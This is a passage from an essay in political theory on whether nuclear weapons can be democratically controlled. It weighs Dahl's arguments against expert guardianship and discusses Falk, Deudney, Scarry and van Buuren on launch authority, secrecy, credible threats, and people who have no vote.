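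Dahl found it almost taboo to ask when it would be right to give in. A social scientist at the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, had tried to study surrender and found the question unwelcome. Paul Bracken, whose book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) supplied many of Dahl's examples, knew of no analysis of how a nuclear war in Europe would end. Bracken doubted that governments could keep control of such a war. A pilot or submarine crew who learned that their families were dead would have a powerful motive to fire, whatever their orders.

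Dahl saw no reason to think the few people who make nuclear policy are especially good at answering such questions. They are trained in other things, and he suspected this training might dull their moral sensitivity. They might also find the moral questions so disturbing that they avoid them. Bracken had written that much strategic debate was a façade of logic that let people get on with their daily work.

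The suspicion that specialists avoid moral questions is too broad, at least today. The Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, published the essay collection *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (Roberts, May and colleagues, 2023). The essays discuss whether deterrence is moral, what popes have said about it, and how policymakers should handle moral complexity. But Dahl's main claim still holds, because it requires only that specialists have no greater right than anyone else to settle these questions. A physicist who has thought carefully about just war can contribute more thoughtfully to the debate, but so can anyone else who has done the same.

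### What specialists know and what they assume

A defender of guardianship could accept all this but reply that today's officials are not true guardians, and that we should find or train people who combine moral understanding with technical knowledge. Dahl thought this would fail because technical knowledge has its own limits.

Experts today have to specialise, which leaves them ignorant of other subjects. Plato's guardians were supposed to master a single science of ruling, but Dahl denied that any such science exists. He suggested a test for philosophers, social scientists or natural scientists who claimed to possess it. The claimants would explain what policies they favoured in a dozen fields, specialists in each field would examine their answers, and the rest of us would judge how well the claimants had done. He expected most people to see that their claim was weak.

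Many judgements that seem technical also rest on non-scientific assumptions about how the world tends to work. Dahl's example was Murphy's law, the popular saying that if something can go wrong, it probably will. It is not an established scientific law, but long experience supports it, and he thought it at least as reliable as many generalisations in social science. Experts who ignore such common sense may be surprised when events do not follow their models. He offered three cases from nuclear policy.

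The most important example concerned multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The United States fitted them to make its missiles more destructive. The Soviet Union then did the same, which made arms control harder because inspectors can count missiles much more easily than the warheads inside them. By the time Dahl wrote, the Pentagon was suggesting that both countries replace these missiles with smaller ones carrying a single warhead. Many critics had predicted the Soviet response when the United States made its decision. According to Dahl, they had relied on common sense and a general view of how the world works.

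His second case was a practical failure, a simple problem that had been overlooked. In 1982 the warning centre of North American air defence, which would tell the president whether an attack was under way, still lacked a reliable source of emergency power.

The third was the president's locked briefcase of strike options, known as the football. Bill Gulley, the official responsible for it from the Johnson to the Carter administration, later wrote that each new president had received at most one briefing on its contents, always before taking office and among dozens of others. The contents changed constantly, but to his knowledge nobody ever brought a president up to date. Only junior officers, aides and the head of the White House Military Office knew the combination. Gulley wrote that if the man carrying the briefcase had had a heart attack on his way to the president, they would have had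 to blow it open.

Dahl concluded that societies should govern their technical experts rather than be governed by them. He cited Georges Clemenceau's remark that war is too important to leave to the generals, and pointed to the slaughter that highly trained generals had caused in the First World War.

The three cases do not support that conclusion equally well. MIRVs fit it best, because predicting how a rival will respond takes political judgement, and the critics seem to have judged better than the planners. Even so, Dahl chose the case after he knew how it had turned out, and he did not count the times when common sense had been wrong. The missing power supply was bad engineering by engineers' own standards, and a competent outside inspector could have found it without any change in who made policy. Von Hippel (1981) argued for that kind of remedy, using reactor safety, plutonium breeder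 reactors and the effects of "limited" nuclear war as case histories to argue that outside peer review of government analysis was necessary, feasible and capable of having a real effect. His reviewers would be other experts, so they would correct official mistakes without giving most citizens a part in the decisions.

The briefcase poses a different problem for people who defend presidential control as democratic control. If Gulley was right, voters had elected a president who did not know his current nuclear options. He formally had sole authority, but he would have depended heavily on the officers who wrote the plans and the aide who could open the lock. Electing the person who gives the order provides less democratic control if that person has to learn the options during the emergency.

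More recent critics have applied Dahl's point about untested assumptions to deterrence. Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describe deterrence theory, apart from its mathematical logic and game theory, as suspect assumptions and speculations about how an adversary would behave. They warn that a belief in special knowledge can lead those in charge into grave error and that it creates the appearance of a "nuclear priesthood". They add that anyone can take part in the speculation. This is a good argument against excluding people from the discussion, but it does not make an outsider's guess about Moscow or Beijing more likely to be right.

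### Choices that no calculation can settle

Dahl thought that recent research on decision-making had exposed a fatal flaw in guardianship that earlier philosophers could not have seen. Defenders of guardianship had often assumed that rulers could reach something close to rational certainty about what was best. But policymakers nearly always choose between options with uncertain results, and they usually have to trade some of one good for more of another.

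Dahl illustrated the problem with a puzzle from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A disease will kill 600 people in the United States unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 people. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme. The same programmes can also be described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people will die. Under the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Most people given this description choose the second programme.

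The two versions differ only in wording. If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, and both programmes save 200 people on average. Yet in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 72 percent of respondents chose the certain rescue in the first version, and 78 percent chose the gamble in the second. Dahl reported their finding that sophisticated respondents reversed themselves as often as naive ones. He also stressed that the puzzle has no single correct answer, since a reasonable person could prefer either programme.

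This result weakens the claim that training makes people consistent about risk. It does not show that voters would be more consistent, because the ordinary respondents made the same mistake. It also means that whoever words the options has considerable influence over a president reading a list of strikes or a citizen reading a ballot paper.

Dahl then described a choice between two nuclear strategies in which, unlike in the disease puzzle, nobody knows the probabilities. One strategy has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it will kill virtually everyone in the United States. The other is considerably less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population.

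Call these strategies A and B. Let *p* be the chance of war under A and *q* the chance of war under B over the same period, with *q* larger than *p*. If the population is *N*, the expected number of deaths is *p* × *N* under A and *q* × *N*/4 under B. A has the lower expected death toll only if *p* is less than *q*/4.

Dahl gave no figures, so these are invented. In a population of 240 million with a 16 percent chance of war under B, the expected death toll under B is 9.6 million. If the chance of war under A is 3 percent, A's expected toll is 7.2 million, and A is better. If the chance is 5 percent, the toll is 12 million, and B is better. A difference of two percentage points changes which is better, and nobody can measure the risk of nuclear war that precisely. Eighty-one years without nuclear use are consistent with annual risks that differ by much more than two points.

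Knowing both probabilities would still not settle the choice, because people using the same estimates could weigh the outcomes differently. The invented figures of 3 and 16 percent favour A on expected deaths, but that calculation treats the death of everyone as four times as bad as the death of a quarter. Someone who also cares about the generations that would never be born, or about the end of a whole society, might consider it ten times as bad. That person would choose B, because A would be better only if its risk were below 1.6 percent. Anyone who wanted above all to rule out the worst result would also choose B, while a person whose main aim was to avoid any nuclear war would choose A.

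Dahl held that when uncertainty and trade-offs combine in this way, the experts' advantage disappears, but this goes too far. An expert may know, as most citizens do not, that the warning centre has no reliable backup power, which gives her a reason to raise her estimate of *p*. Experts can also help rule out implausible numbers and explain what a given strategy would do. But they cannot calculate how much worse it is to lose everyone than to lose a quarter, and the choice in this example depends on that.

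### Power and its effects on guardians

Even a ruler who knew the right answer might not act on it. A true guardian also needs what Dahl called virtue, a reliable willingness to put the public good ahead of personal interests. He doubted that guardians would stay virtuous, mainly because, as Lord Acton said, power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely.

John Stuart Mill gave a second reason, that people's rights and interests are secure only when they are able and ready to defend them themselves. His argument applies even when rulers mean no harm. In 1861, when British workers had no vote, he asked whether any member of Parliament ever looked at a question through a worker's eyes, but he did not accuse members of deliberately sacrificing workers' interests.

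Dahl called these sayings practical judgements, not scientific laws, and supported them with the record of twentieth-century authoritarian governments that claimed to be the only true guardians of the common good. Their rulers had confirmed Acton's warning. They had also been prone to serious blunders, because subordinates distorted the information they passed upward and nobody restrained the rulers' eccentricities. No such regime had found a satisfactory way to identify, train and, when necessary, remove its guardians. In 1998 Dahl added that if guardians choose their own successors, an aristocracy of talent may decay into an oligarchy of birth, but if they do not, someone else has to be qualified to choose.

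In the 1985 lecture, Dahl explicitly excluded American nuclear officials from this part of the argument. They worked under political controls that were formal and to some extent real, had grown up in a culture that valued democracy, and might be sensitive to public opinion. He thought that abuse of their authority was possible and a serious problem. But the theory of guardianship proposes the much more extreme step of permanently transferring all authority, which the people could reverse only by revolution. Acton's warning about absolute power therefore applies directly to a dictator with nuclear weapons, and less strongly to a president who faces re-election.

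Mill's point is more useful for democracies. Officials and voters share an interest in surviving a crisis, but their interests may differ over which weapons to buy. The scientists and officers who decide the size of India's arsenal may also have different interests from voters.

### A cautious chooser and an optimistic one

Dahl argued that a person's attitude to risk is partly a moral matter. This meant he could not defend democracy by assuming that everyone is cautious, so he tried to show that both cautious and optimistic people should prefer it to guardianship.

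A cautious person follows a minimax strategy, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Dahl compared how democracy and authoritarian rule fail, and wrote that an imperfect democracy is a misfortune for its people, but an imperfect authoritarian regime is an abomination. Leaders whom no electorate controlled had made the worst blunders of the century.

An optimist compares the two systems at their best. Under perfect guardians, only the guardians would have the freedom to help make the laws they live under, while in a perfect democracy everyone would have it. Dahl added that a people that governs itself can learn from its mistakes and develop its capacity for moral judgement, while guardianship stunts that capacity, as excessive paternalism does in an individual.

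Dahl's comparison is persuasive when applied to whole systems of government, but weaker when applied to nuclear weapons alone. The worst result there is a full-scale nuclear war, which would be about as bad whether an elected president or a dictator started it. A cautious person would want to know which system makes such a war less likely, and Dahl's comparison does not show this.

There is also a limit to how much democracies can learn from mistakes with nuclear weapons. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that armies misunderstood the machine gun at first and needed time and failure to learn how to use it, but that no sane person would learn to use nuclear weapons this way. Democracies can't learn this way either, but they can still learn from choices that stop short of war, as the United States did with MIRVs, provided that the public hears about them.

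### Why citizens should decide

Even if Dahl is right that nuclear officials have no special moral authority, it does not follow that the judgement of a majority should prevail. Perhaps nobody is well qualified. Shaveko (2024) makes this objection in *Демократия и содержательная справедливость* ("Democracy and Substantive Justice"), responding to the version of the argument in Dahl's *Democracy and its critics* (1989). He writes that even if moral truths do not exist or nobody can know them, this does not establish that everyone affected should decide.

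Shaveko finds the same gap in Dahl's use of Acton. If power corrupts, somebody should watch the rulers, but it need not be the people as a whole. Different parts of the elite could check one another, or a country could screen its rulers as strictly as it screens judges. He doubts that ordinary voters have the time or motive to work through hard moral questions, and he notes that election campaigns rarely cover them in depth. He borrows an example from the philosopher Carlos Nino, in which everyone else in an apartment building votes to make one ground-floor resident pay for repairing the lift. The decision is unfair even though it serves nearly everyone's interests.

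In *On Democracy*, Dahl began from the principle that a government should give equal consideration to every person's good. He added a presumption of personal autonomy, that each adult should judge what is best for herself unless someone makes a highly convincing case to the contrary. He argued that no group is so clearly better qualified to govern that it should have complete and final authority over the state, and concluded that every adult subject to the laws should count as qualified to take part in making them. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants to exclude some of these adults as unfit.

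This answers the charge of a simple logical error, but the presumption covers less than Dahl needed. It gives a person authority over her own life, while a vote on nuclear targets also affects people who have no vote. Dahl had rejected the guardians' favourite analogies by insisting that choosing a doctor is very different from making decisions that a state enforces on everyone. That difference also makes it harder to derive a right to govern from personal autonomy.

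Dahl recognised the difficulty and asked separately whether most adults are competent to take part in governing. He answered mainly from history. Workers, women, slaves and Black citizens of the American South had all lived under governments that claimed to consider their interests while denying them a vote, and those governments had protected them badly. This is good evidence for giving everyone a vote, but weaker evidence that voters should settle a particular question such as first use, because people with equal political power can still choose to appoint someone else to decide.

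Shaveko also objects to Dahl's comparison with doctors. Patients may refuse treatment, but they do not vote on who may practise medicine, since the profession decides who is competent. This objection is fair when applied to certifying people to maintain a warhead or run a warning centre. It applies much less to the five moral questions, because no comparable body could certify somebody as competent to decide how many foreign civilians a government may threaten to kill. Shaveko thinks that moral philosophers reason better than most people about such matters, but he does not conclude that they may impose their views. He wants them to help citizens understand their own principles, which is close to what Dahl praised the bishops for doing.

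### The partial guardianship that exists

Almost nobody in the American debate defends the full form of guardianship that Dahl attacked. Slocombe and Feaver defend launch control by an elected president, and both want Congress to have a role. They could accept that no group deserves complete and final authority over the state without changing their position. If Dahl's argument applied only to Plato's city and its authoritarian imitators, it would have little bearing on Washington or London.

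Parts of Dahl's argument also apply to officials whose power is not permanent. His argument about moral questions applies because an elected president's advisers have no more moral authority over the choice of targets than a dictator's would. The argument about technical knowledge applies too, although it mainly supports independent review and better briefings for presidents. The argument about corruption is much weaker when voters can remove the ruler, which leaves the charge of alienation to consider.

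van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, takes from the political theorist Josiah Ober a further condition for democratic delegation: voters need distinct candidates to choose between, as well as information and the power to remove a leader. American voters can remove a president, but the candidates may not disagree about nuclear policy, and voters cannot compare them on plans they have never seen. The American arrangement is therefore partly delegated and partly alienated, and the alienated part is largest where the plans are most secret.

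One response is to let the public choose the ends and leave the means to specialists. Schaefer (1986), reviewing the 1985 book, read Dahl in roughly this way. She thought he accepted that people must leave some decisions to better-informed bodies, but denied that those bodies are better at making value choices. Believing that they are would turn citizens into "political children" whose parents decide for them.

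Dahl's own examples show how hard it would be to divide the work so neatly. Citizens need some idea of how likely first use is to escalate before they can decide whether it is ever acceptable, and they need to know how many people an attack would kill before they can decide whether a government may aim at military bases near cities. The specialists who supply these estimates will influence the moral choice, and citizens who cannot check the estimates may approve a decision that the specialists have largely made.

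*Foreign Policy In Focus* objects that Dahl wanted democracy to adapt to nuclear weapons, and favours abolishing the weapons for the sake of democracy. Abolition would remove the launch decision, but a country would still have to judge the risk of disarming when others might not, which is one of Dahl's five questions. Dahl never claimed to have solved the problem of expert influence. In 1985 he proposed one way to reduce it, the minipopulus, a body of randomly chosen citizens who would study an issue at length. In 1998 he wrote that supporters of democracy would be foolish to ignore the question of how to combine political equality with reliance on experts, but that he would "have to ignore it here."

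## Whether nuclear weapons can be democratically controlled at all

Dahl thought that citizens could recover some control over nuclear weapons if democracies found better ways to inform the public. Other writers argue that nuclear weapons act too fast and destroy too much for any public to control them, so a country that keeps them gives up part of its democracy whatever procedures it adopts.

### Permanent emergency and nuclear despotism

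Richard Falk's *Nuclear Weapons and the End of Democracy* (1982) is an early statement of this view. Falk, an American scholar of international law, argued that the existence of nuclear weapons damages democracy even if there is never a nuclear war. A leader and a few advisers can start such a war without any effective check by citizens, and they simply assume that citizens could not take part in the decision. Falk concluded that restoring democracy depends on reducing and eventually abolishing nuclear weapons.

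In a 1986 essay that van Buuren draws on (reprinted in Falk 2019), Falk compared nuclear command with emergency powers. Many constitutions let the executive act without the legislature during a crisis, on the understanding that this is temporary. But a nuclear war could break out at any time, so a government that needs emergency powers to fight one needs them permanently. Falk also expected little from elections. Voters may give a government a mandate to reduce the risk of nuclear war, but the bureaucracy that controls national security policy can prevent the government from carrying it out. He thought most of the peace movement had overlooked this and was pursuing remedies that could achieve very little.

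The comparison with emergency powers fits the launch decision well but the rest of nuclear policy poorly. Submarines, for example, took years to build, and no emergency stopped parliaments from debating them.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney calls the concentration of launch authority nuclear despotism. *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism* (Doyle, 2013) quotes his claim that nuclear explosives are "intrinsically despotic" for three related reasons: decisions about their use must be fast, one individual makes them, and the groups they would affect cannot have their interests represented at that moment. Deudney adds that nuclear use becomes more likely when it depends on one fallible and corruptible person.

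This argument rests mostly on speed. Deudney (2024) points out in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that ballistic missiles made it possible to strike any place on Earth from any other in less than an hour. One strategist had already warned in 1946 that "there will be no time". A government that must decide within minutes cannot summon a legislature, so it has to settle beforehand who will decide.

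Deudney concedes that nuclear weapons have not made political life as a whole despotic. The leaders of nuclear-armed democracies still face elections, courts and legislatures. Doyle argues that this is because deterrence, unlike the world wars, has not required the state to mobilise its whole population and industry. Some scholars go further and credit nuclear weapons with protecting democracy, since a country that relied on conventional forces alone might have needed a much larger army and a more controlling government.

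Doyle finds a dilemma here for liberal political theory. The philosopher John Rawls held that as long as outlaw states might threaten liberal democracies, those democracies should keep some nuclear weapons. Rawls wanted to protect constitutional government, but according to Doyle, relying on these weapons requires a government to suspend part of its constitution, because no legislature can share the decision to use them. Doyle suspects that Rawls would have put physical survival first, since a constitution is worthless to a society that no longer exists. That is a serious reason to accept one-person control, but only if survival requires it.

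### Congress, soldiers and the US Constitution

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry, a professor of aesthetics at Harvard, based her case against nuclear weapons on American law. *Bomb Control*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, summarizes her as arguing that nuclear weapons violate both the spirit of social contract theory and the letter of the US Constitution.

Scarry thinks the Constitution puts two checks on war. Congress has to declare it, and the population has to fight it. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy*, a profile of Scarry, quotes her as saying that "soldiers ratify a war" and gives several of her examples of them using the second check. About 250,000 men deserted from the Confederate army in the American Civil War. After the First World War, Winston Churchill wrote that he wanted to support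 the anti-Bolshevik side in Russia but that the soldiers would not let him.

Scarry calls nuclear weapons "out-of-ratio" weapons because they let a very small number of people kill a very large number. They remove two checks on a president's power to wage war. A president who needs only a few officers and crews does not have to persuade a population to enlist, and an attack that lasts minutes leaves no time for Congress to vote. Scarry believes a country cannot have a monarchy for nuclear war and a healthier government for everything else. Congress has declared war in five conflicts, most recently the Second World War, and she believes that losing this responsibility "infantilized" it in general.

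The dates fit Scarry's account, but there are other explanations. Five declared wars in more than 150 years is a small number, and well before 1945 presidents often sent troops abroad without a declaration, especially to Central America and the Caribbean. The wars in Korea and Vietnam lasted years and needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and nuclear weapons did not prevent presidents from asking Congress to declare war. Scarry may also make too much of soldiers' consent. Governments conscripted men and shot deserters, and millions of soldiers fought for four years in the First World War. Still, soldiers' ability to refuse to fight is some check on conventional war, even if a slow and unreliable one, whereas people at home can do nothing to slow a nuclear war once it has started.

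In 1982 the constitutional scholar Arthur Miller argued that the Constitution, properly understood, forbids the government to keep a nuclear arsenal. Alfange (1982), in *Wisdom, Constitutionality, and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, shared Miller's fear of the weapons but rejected his legal argument. Congress has the power to raise armies and maintain a navy, and Alfange found nothing in the Constitution or in any judicial decision to suggest that this excludes the power to choose their weapons. In his view, the commander in chief may decide which of those weapons to use once hostilities have begun. Congress's power to declare war limits what a president may do before then, but the limit applies equally to rifles and hydrogen bombs.

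Alfange's reply to Miller only partly weakens Scarry's case. If Alfange is right, owning nuclear weapons is lawful, and so is using them in a war that Congress has approved. Retaliation is also hard to challenge, because the drafters of 1787 deliberately left presidents free to repel sudden attacks. Scarry's objection still holds against a surprise nuclear attack on a country with which the United States was at peace, because such an attack would start a war that Congress had not declared. The same objection would apply equally to a surprise attack with conventional bombs.

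Alfange also asked who would enforce a constitutional ban, since Miller relied on judges to do so. Alfange recalled Judge Learned Hand's dislike of being ruled by "a bevy of Platonic Guardians" and saw no general reason to expect judges to choose wiser policies than Congress or the president. If the Supreme Court abolished the arsenal, a few unelected people would have made the decision, which is closer to guardianship than the present system is.

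### Three ways for citizens to have control

Scarry's legal argument could show at most that the United States breaks its own rules. Van Buuren, a researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, asks whether any democratic procedure in any country could control nuclear weapons. She sets aside whether the weapons are moral, because by her definition a democracy may pursue any ends its people choose, provided they really control the choice. She also accepts, for the sake of argument, that deterrence prevents some attacks and does more good than harm, because a democracy that believed otherwise would have no reason to keep the weapons.

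She describes three modes of control. In the representative mode, citizens choose and remove the people who decide. In the pluralist mode, organisations such as parties, unions, campaign groups and rival branches of government put pressure on officials between elections. This counts as democratic only if a group's power is roughly proportional to the number of people it represents, so pressure from a rich lobby may not qualify. In the participatory mode, citizens decide for themselves, through referendums, citizens' assemblies or united action such as a refusal to fight.

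A policy is democratic if at least one of these modes gives citizens meaningful power over it. All three modes require political freedom, political equality and enough public information. Van Buuren then looks for opportunities for citizens to use any of them, either by agreeing to a policy before a nuclear war or by holding leaders to account afterwards.

### Does the launch decision have to be fast?

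One-person control rules out pluralist and participatory control at the moment of launch. Deudney attributes one-person control to the weapons themselves. Van Buuren breaks Deudney's argument into steps and finds that each depends on an assumption.

She begins by separating first use from retaliation, because only retaliation has to happen within minutes. According to a legal study she cites, an American estimate from 1985 gave the government two or three days after a Soviet attack on Europe to choose whether to use nuclear weapons first. A government facing imminent defeat, or considering a pre-emptive strike, might have less time, but still far more than if missiles were already in the air. It could consult a small group of legislators or judges in secret. It could consult more widely if the target country had no nuclear-armed defender, because a leak would then not expose the government's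 own country to nuclear attack.

The case for one-person control therefore holds only if a country must be able to retaliate, must do so quickly, and has nobody else who can give the order.

*Must a country be able to retaliate?* Retaliation cannot stop missiles already on their way. It could reduce later damage by destroying weapons the enemy has not yet fired, but only if there is still a country to protect. By a 1954 estimate, ten hydrogen bombs of ten megatons each would effectively destroy the United Kingdom, and a similar estimate for France is about fifteen. A large country might survive a first attack and gain from striking back. For a small country, retaliation is useful only as a threat that may prevent an attack.

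How certain that threat needs to be is disputed. Suppose an attacker expects to gain *G* from an attack, expects to lose *L* if the victim retaliates, and thinks the chance of retaliation is *p*. Attacking is worthwhile only when *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If the loss would be a hundred times the gain, a chance of just over 1 percent is enough to deter. This reasoning underlies existential deterrence, the view that an arsenal deters because it exists and its owner might use it, so a government does not need to guarantee a response. But nobody can observe how an enemy estimates *p*, and an enemy that badly wants something may set *G* very high, so governments try to make retaliation as certain as possible.

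*Must retaliation be fast?* Van Buuren notes that all the nuclear-armed democracies are thought to have weapons that could survive a first strike, mostly on submarines or mobile launchers. These could be used to retaliate days, weeks or even months later. American missiles in fixed silos are more exposed, but the United States does not depend on them alone. The people entitled to give the order are harder to protect. Politicians gather in capitals, and a single strike could kill all of them. A country could plan to rebuild its leadership before retaliating, as India does. But the survivors might be unable to form a government, or an enemy might invade before they did.

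Several governments have authorised officers or deputies in advance to order a nuclear strike. This removes the need for a quick decision but gives it to people whom voters did not choose and sometimes cannot identify. The secret deputy reported in France, nicknamed the *inconnu de province* ("unknown person from the provinces"), cannot answer to a public that does not know who the deputy is. Van Buuren describes the choice as one between "nuclear monarchy and disordered nuclear oligarchy". She finds it paradoxical that democrats' wish for an elected leader to decide leaves too little time for democratic debate, because that leader may be dead within minutes.

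Her analysis weakens Deudney's claim considerably. Speed makes one-person control necessary only if a country insists on prompt and nearly certain retaliation ordered by its elected leader. That is a strategic choice, though an understandable one, because being wrong could lead to the country's destruction.

The history of nuclear command also suggests that the need for speed was not the original reason for concentrating power. The American president already had the launch decision in 1948, before any other country had the bomb. India reserves the final decision for its prime minister even though it is prepared to retaliate late. Small groups also made the decisions to build the bomb, which were not so urgent. The need for speed helps explain why governments resist sharing the launch decision today, but the habit of leaving the armed forces and their secrets to the executive seems to explain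 more of why so few people were given it originally. A country that no longer needed to retaliate within minutes could share the decision, but might well choose not to.

### Voters who want to threaten but not to use

If citizens cannot take part in the launch decision, they might at least choose a leader who shares their views on it. The requirements of a credible threat also make this difficult.

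Once deterrence has failed, retaliation may serve no purpose except revenge, and first use against a nuclear-armed enemy invites destruction. Leaders therefore have to convince an enemy that they would use nuclear weapons even if doing so might be irrational at the time. According to Van Buuren, if most citizens are willing to use the weapons, they can say so, and their openness strengthens the threat. If most do not want to use the weapons or threaten to use them, they can vote to disarm. But if most want to deter an attack but never fire, they cannot say so without telling the enemy that the threat is a bluff.

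Candidates face the same difficulty, because anyone who wants to practise deterrence but would never launch has to sound like someone who would. A voter may support a candidate who threatens to launch, believing that he is bluffing, and be wrong. If voters instead take every candidate at his word, voters who want deterrence without use have nobody to vote for. Many voters would probably accept nuclear use in some cases and only the threat of it in others, but they cannot debate where to draw the line without showing the enemy which threats are empty.

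In Britain's 2017 general election, the Labour Party promised to renew the country's missile submarines, although its leader, Jeremy Corbyn, had said in 2015 that he would never use nuclear weapons. His critics replied that such a deterrent would deter nobody. Voters could therefore support a party with something close to a policy of deterrence without use, which van Buuren's argument suggests should be impossible. As she would predict, Corbyn's openness made the policy less credible, but nobody knows how much difference this would have made to an enemy. A rival could not be sure that Corbyn would keep his word after an attack, or that he would still be in office. If existential deterrence is right, even a small doubt might be enough to deter an attack.

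Van Buuren recognises this possibility but thinks it would require something like "doublethink". Citizens would have to believe both that the arsenal frightens an enemy because the government might use it and that the government never will. She thinks this is logically possible but hard to sustain in a frightened country.

Governments also keep bluffs secret outside nuclear policy. A government may say it never pays ransoms while being privately willing to pay, and voters cannot learn the truth without making the declaration useless. But in such cases voters can eventually judge the results and vote accordingly. A nuclear bluff is tested only when deterrence fails, and by then it may be too late for a vote to matter.

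Despite this problem, citizens can still publicly debate much of nuclear policy, including the size of an arsenal, its cost, and whether to promise never to strike first. A promise of no first use gives up some threats but keeps the threat of retaliation, so a majority can support it without exposing a bluff.

Falk warned that if deterrence depends on convincing an enemy that a country is determined, its government might see public dissent as a danger and try to suppress it. Van Buuren reports that no nuclear-armed democracy has formally restricted free speech to protect deterrence. Israel does censor discussion of its arsenal, but it does so because it does not officially admit having one. Governments have protected the credibility of their threats from public opinion mainly by giving the decision to use nuclear weapons to one person, who can act even if most citizens object.

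### How long the secrets last

Voters could still judge a nuclear decision after it was made and punish the people responsible, provided they knew about it. Van Buuren cites the historian Matthew Connelly's finding that American nuclear documents are declassified after an average of 57 years. At that rate, papers written in 2026 would become public around 2083, long after most of the officials involved had died.

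Scarry found a similar delay for nuclear crises. Harvard Magazine lists nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to it. They include Johnson's thoughts of attacking China to stop it from building the bomb, and Nixon's response when North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969. Scarry says the public knew nothing about eight of the nine and typically found out 30 or 40 years later. She probably overstates this, because Eisenhower told a press conference in March 1955, during the Taiwan crisis, that he saw no reason not to use the weapons on strictly military targets. But even when the public heard a threat, it did not see the private deliberations that would have shown how serious it was.

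Van Buuren identifies three defensible reasons for nuclear secrecy, which are to prevent other countries from copying the weapons, to keep an enemy from finding and destroying them, and to make threats believable. None of these sets a clear limit on secrecy, so officials can nearly always justify more. She reports that the US military denied accidents and distorted their history to appear infallible, and that governments greatly understated the cost of their arsenals. Governments kept voters uninformed about the costs and risks of nuclear weapons, and about the decision to pursue them, in Britain, in France, and in Sweden, which had a weapons programme but never built a bomb. Van Buuren adds that secrecy caused physical harm in Polynesia, where it helped to hide the radioactive contamination of thousands of civilians during French nuclear tests.

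The public is sometimes ignorant even of information that isn't secret. In a 2004 poll that Harvard Magazine cites, most Americans guessed that their country had about 200 nuclear weapons. The true number was in the thousands, and independent researchers had been publishing good estimates for years. Publishing more documents would help people who want to hold officials to account, but it would not by itself make most voters well informed.

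Democracies can control secrets without publishing them by deciding openly what kinds of information to keep secret, for what purpose and for how long, and then checking whether officials have kept to those limits. This would work for bomb designs and submarine locations, and it would allow governments to release accident records and costs much sooner. It does not work for a bluff, because admitting that the government is hiding its real intentions about nuclear use does nearly as much damage as revealing them. So most nuclear secrecy is a choice, and the part that is hardest to avoid depends on a belief that threats have to be convincing.

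### What no strategy can change

The limits described so far come from governments' beliefs about deterrence. If a country accepted delayed or uncertain retaliation and relied on existential deterrence, its citizens could in principle debate nuclear strategy openly, and more people could take part in decisions. Van Buuren argues that nuclear weapons would still be incompatible with democracy because of three features that no strategy can remove.

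One reason to doubt that nuclear weapons can be democratically controlled is that nobody can stop or reverse a nuclear war in time. In a conventional war, people can resist the draft, strike in arms factories or desert. Van Buuren agrees with Scarry that this gives the public some control even after the fighting has started. A nuclear launch needs no help from the public, and the missiles arrive within minutes.

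Using nuclear weapons is irreversible, but so are many other decisions democracies make. Conventional bombing also kills people, and a parliament can approve a dam that permanently floods a valley. People don't usually consider such decisions undemocratic simply because they are final. Whether they are democratic depends on whether citizens agreed to them beforehand and can hold somebody responsible afterwards.

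Van Buuren's second feature is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible afterwards. A nuclear war with another nuclear power would probably kill many of the leaders, voters and judges who might do so, and it would wreck the institutions they would need. Survivors might not know who had started the war, since records could burn and each side might believe the other had fired first. Several democracies have recovered after a foreign occupation, but Van Buuren thinks mass death on this scale would leave much less of a democracy to restore.

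Van Buuren's argument is strongest for a large war. After the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, American institutions were intact, and voters could judge Truman's party in the elections of 1946 and 1948. Institutions could also survive, and voters could judge their government, after an attack on a country without nuclear weapons or powerful allies. Van Buuren accepts that her limit may not apply to every use, but she considers the fundamental limit to be that any arsenal gives its owner the power to destroy the democracy that is supposed to control it.

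Van Buuren may still put too much weight on punishment after a launch. Citizens could control a leader by agreeing to a rule in advance, such as a ban on first use, and by requiring several officials to approve any launch. These measures would work by preventing an unlawful launch, so they would not depend on a court surviving to punish one. They could not undo a nuclear war, and a group of officials could break the rule together. But they would give citizens more control than they have now, and van Buuren herself says such partial improvements are worth having. Her verdict of incompatibility is convincing if full democratic control requires accountability even in the worst case, but less so if strong prior control is enough.

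### People who have no vote

Van Buuren's third feature is that the wrong public controls the weapons. A large nuclear war could disrupt the climate and cause famine in countries that took no part in it. Van Buuren calculates that if every American and Russian could vote on whether to start such a war, only about 6 percent of humanity would have a say.

Van Buuren relies on two principles about who should count as the public for a decision. Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. The narrower all-subjected principle includes only the people whom a state coerces. She thinks nuclear weapons violate both principles. A threat can coerce people even if nobody carries it out, as the threat of prison restrains people who never go there. A nuclear threat works by putting a whole population at risk, so it limits what that population can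 do. Her example is Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, which restrict the choices of Ukrainians and of countries that might help them.

American allies that rely on US nuclear weapons to deter attacks are a clear case, because their citizens cannot vote for the president who would decide whether to use the weapons. In the 1980s the United States secretly replaced the nuclear weapons it kept in the Netherlands, despite the largest protests in Dutch history. The Dutch may have chosen the alliance democratically, but in Dahl's terms they had alienated their authority over the weapons on their soil.

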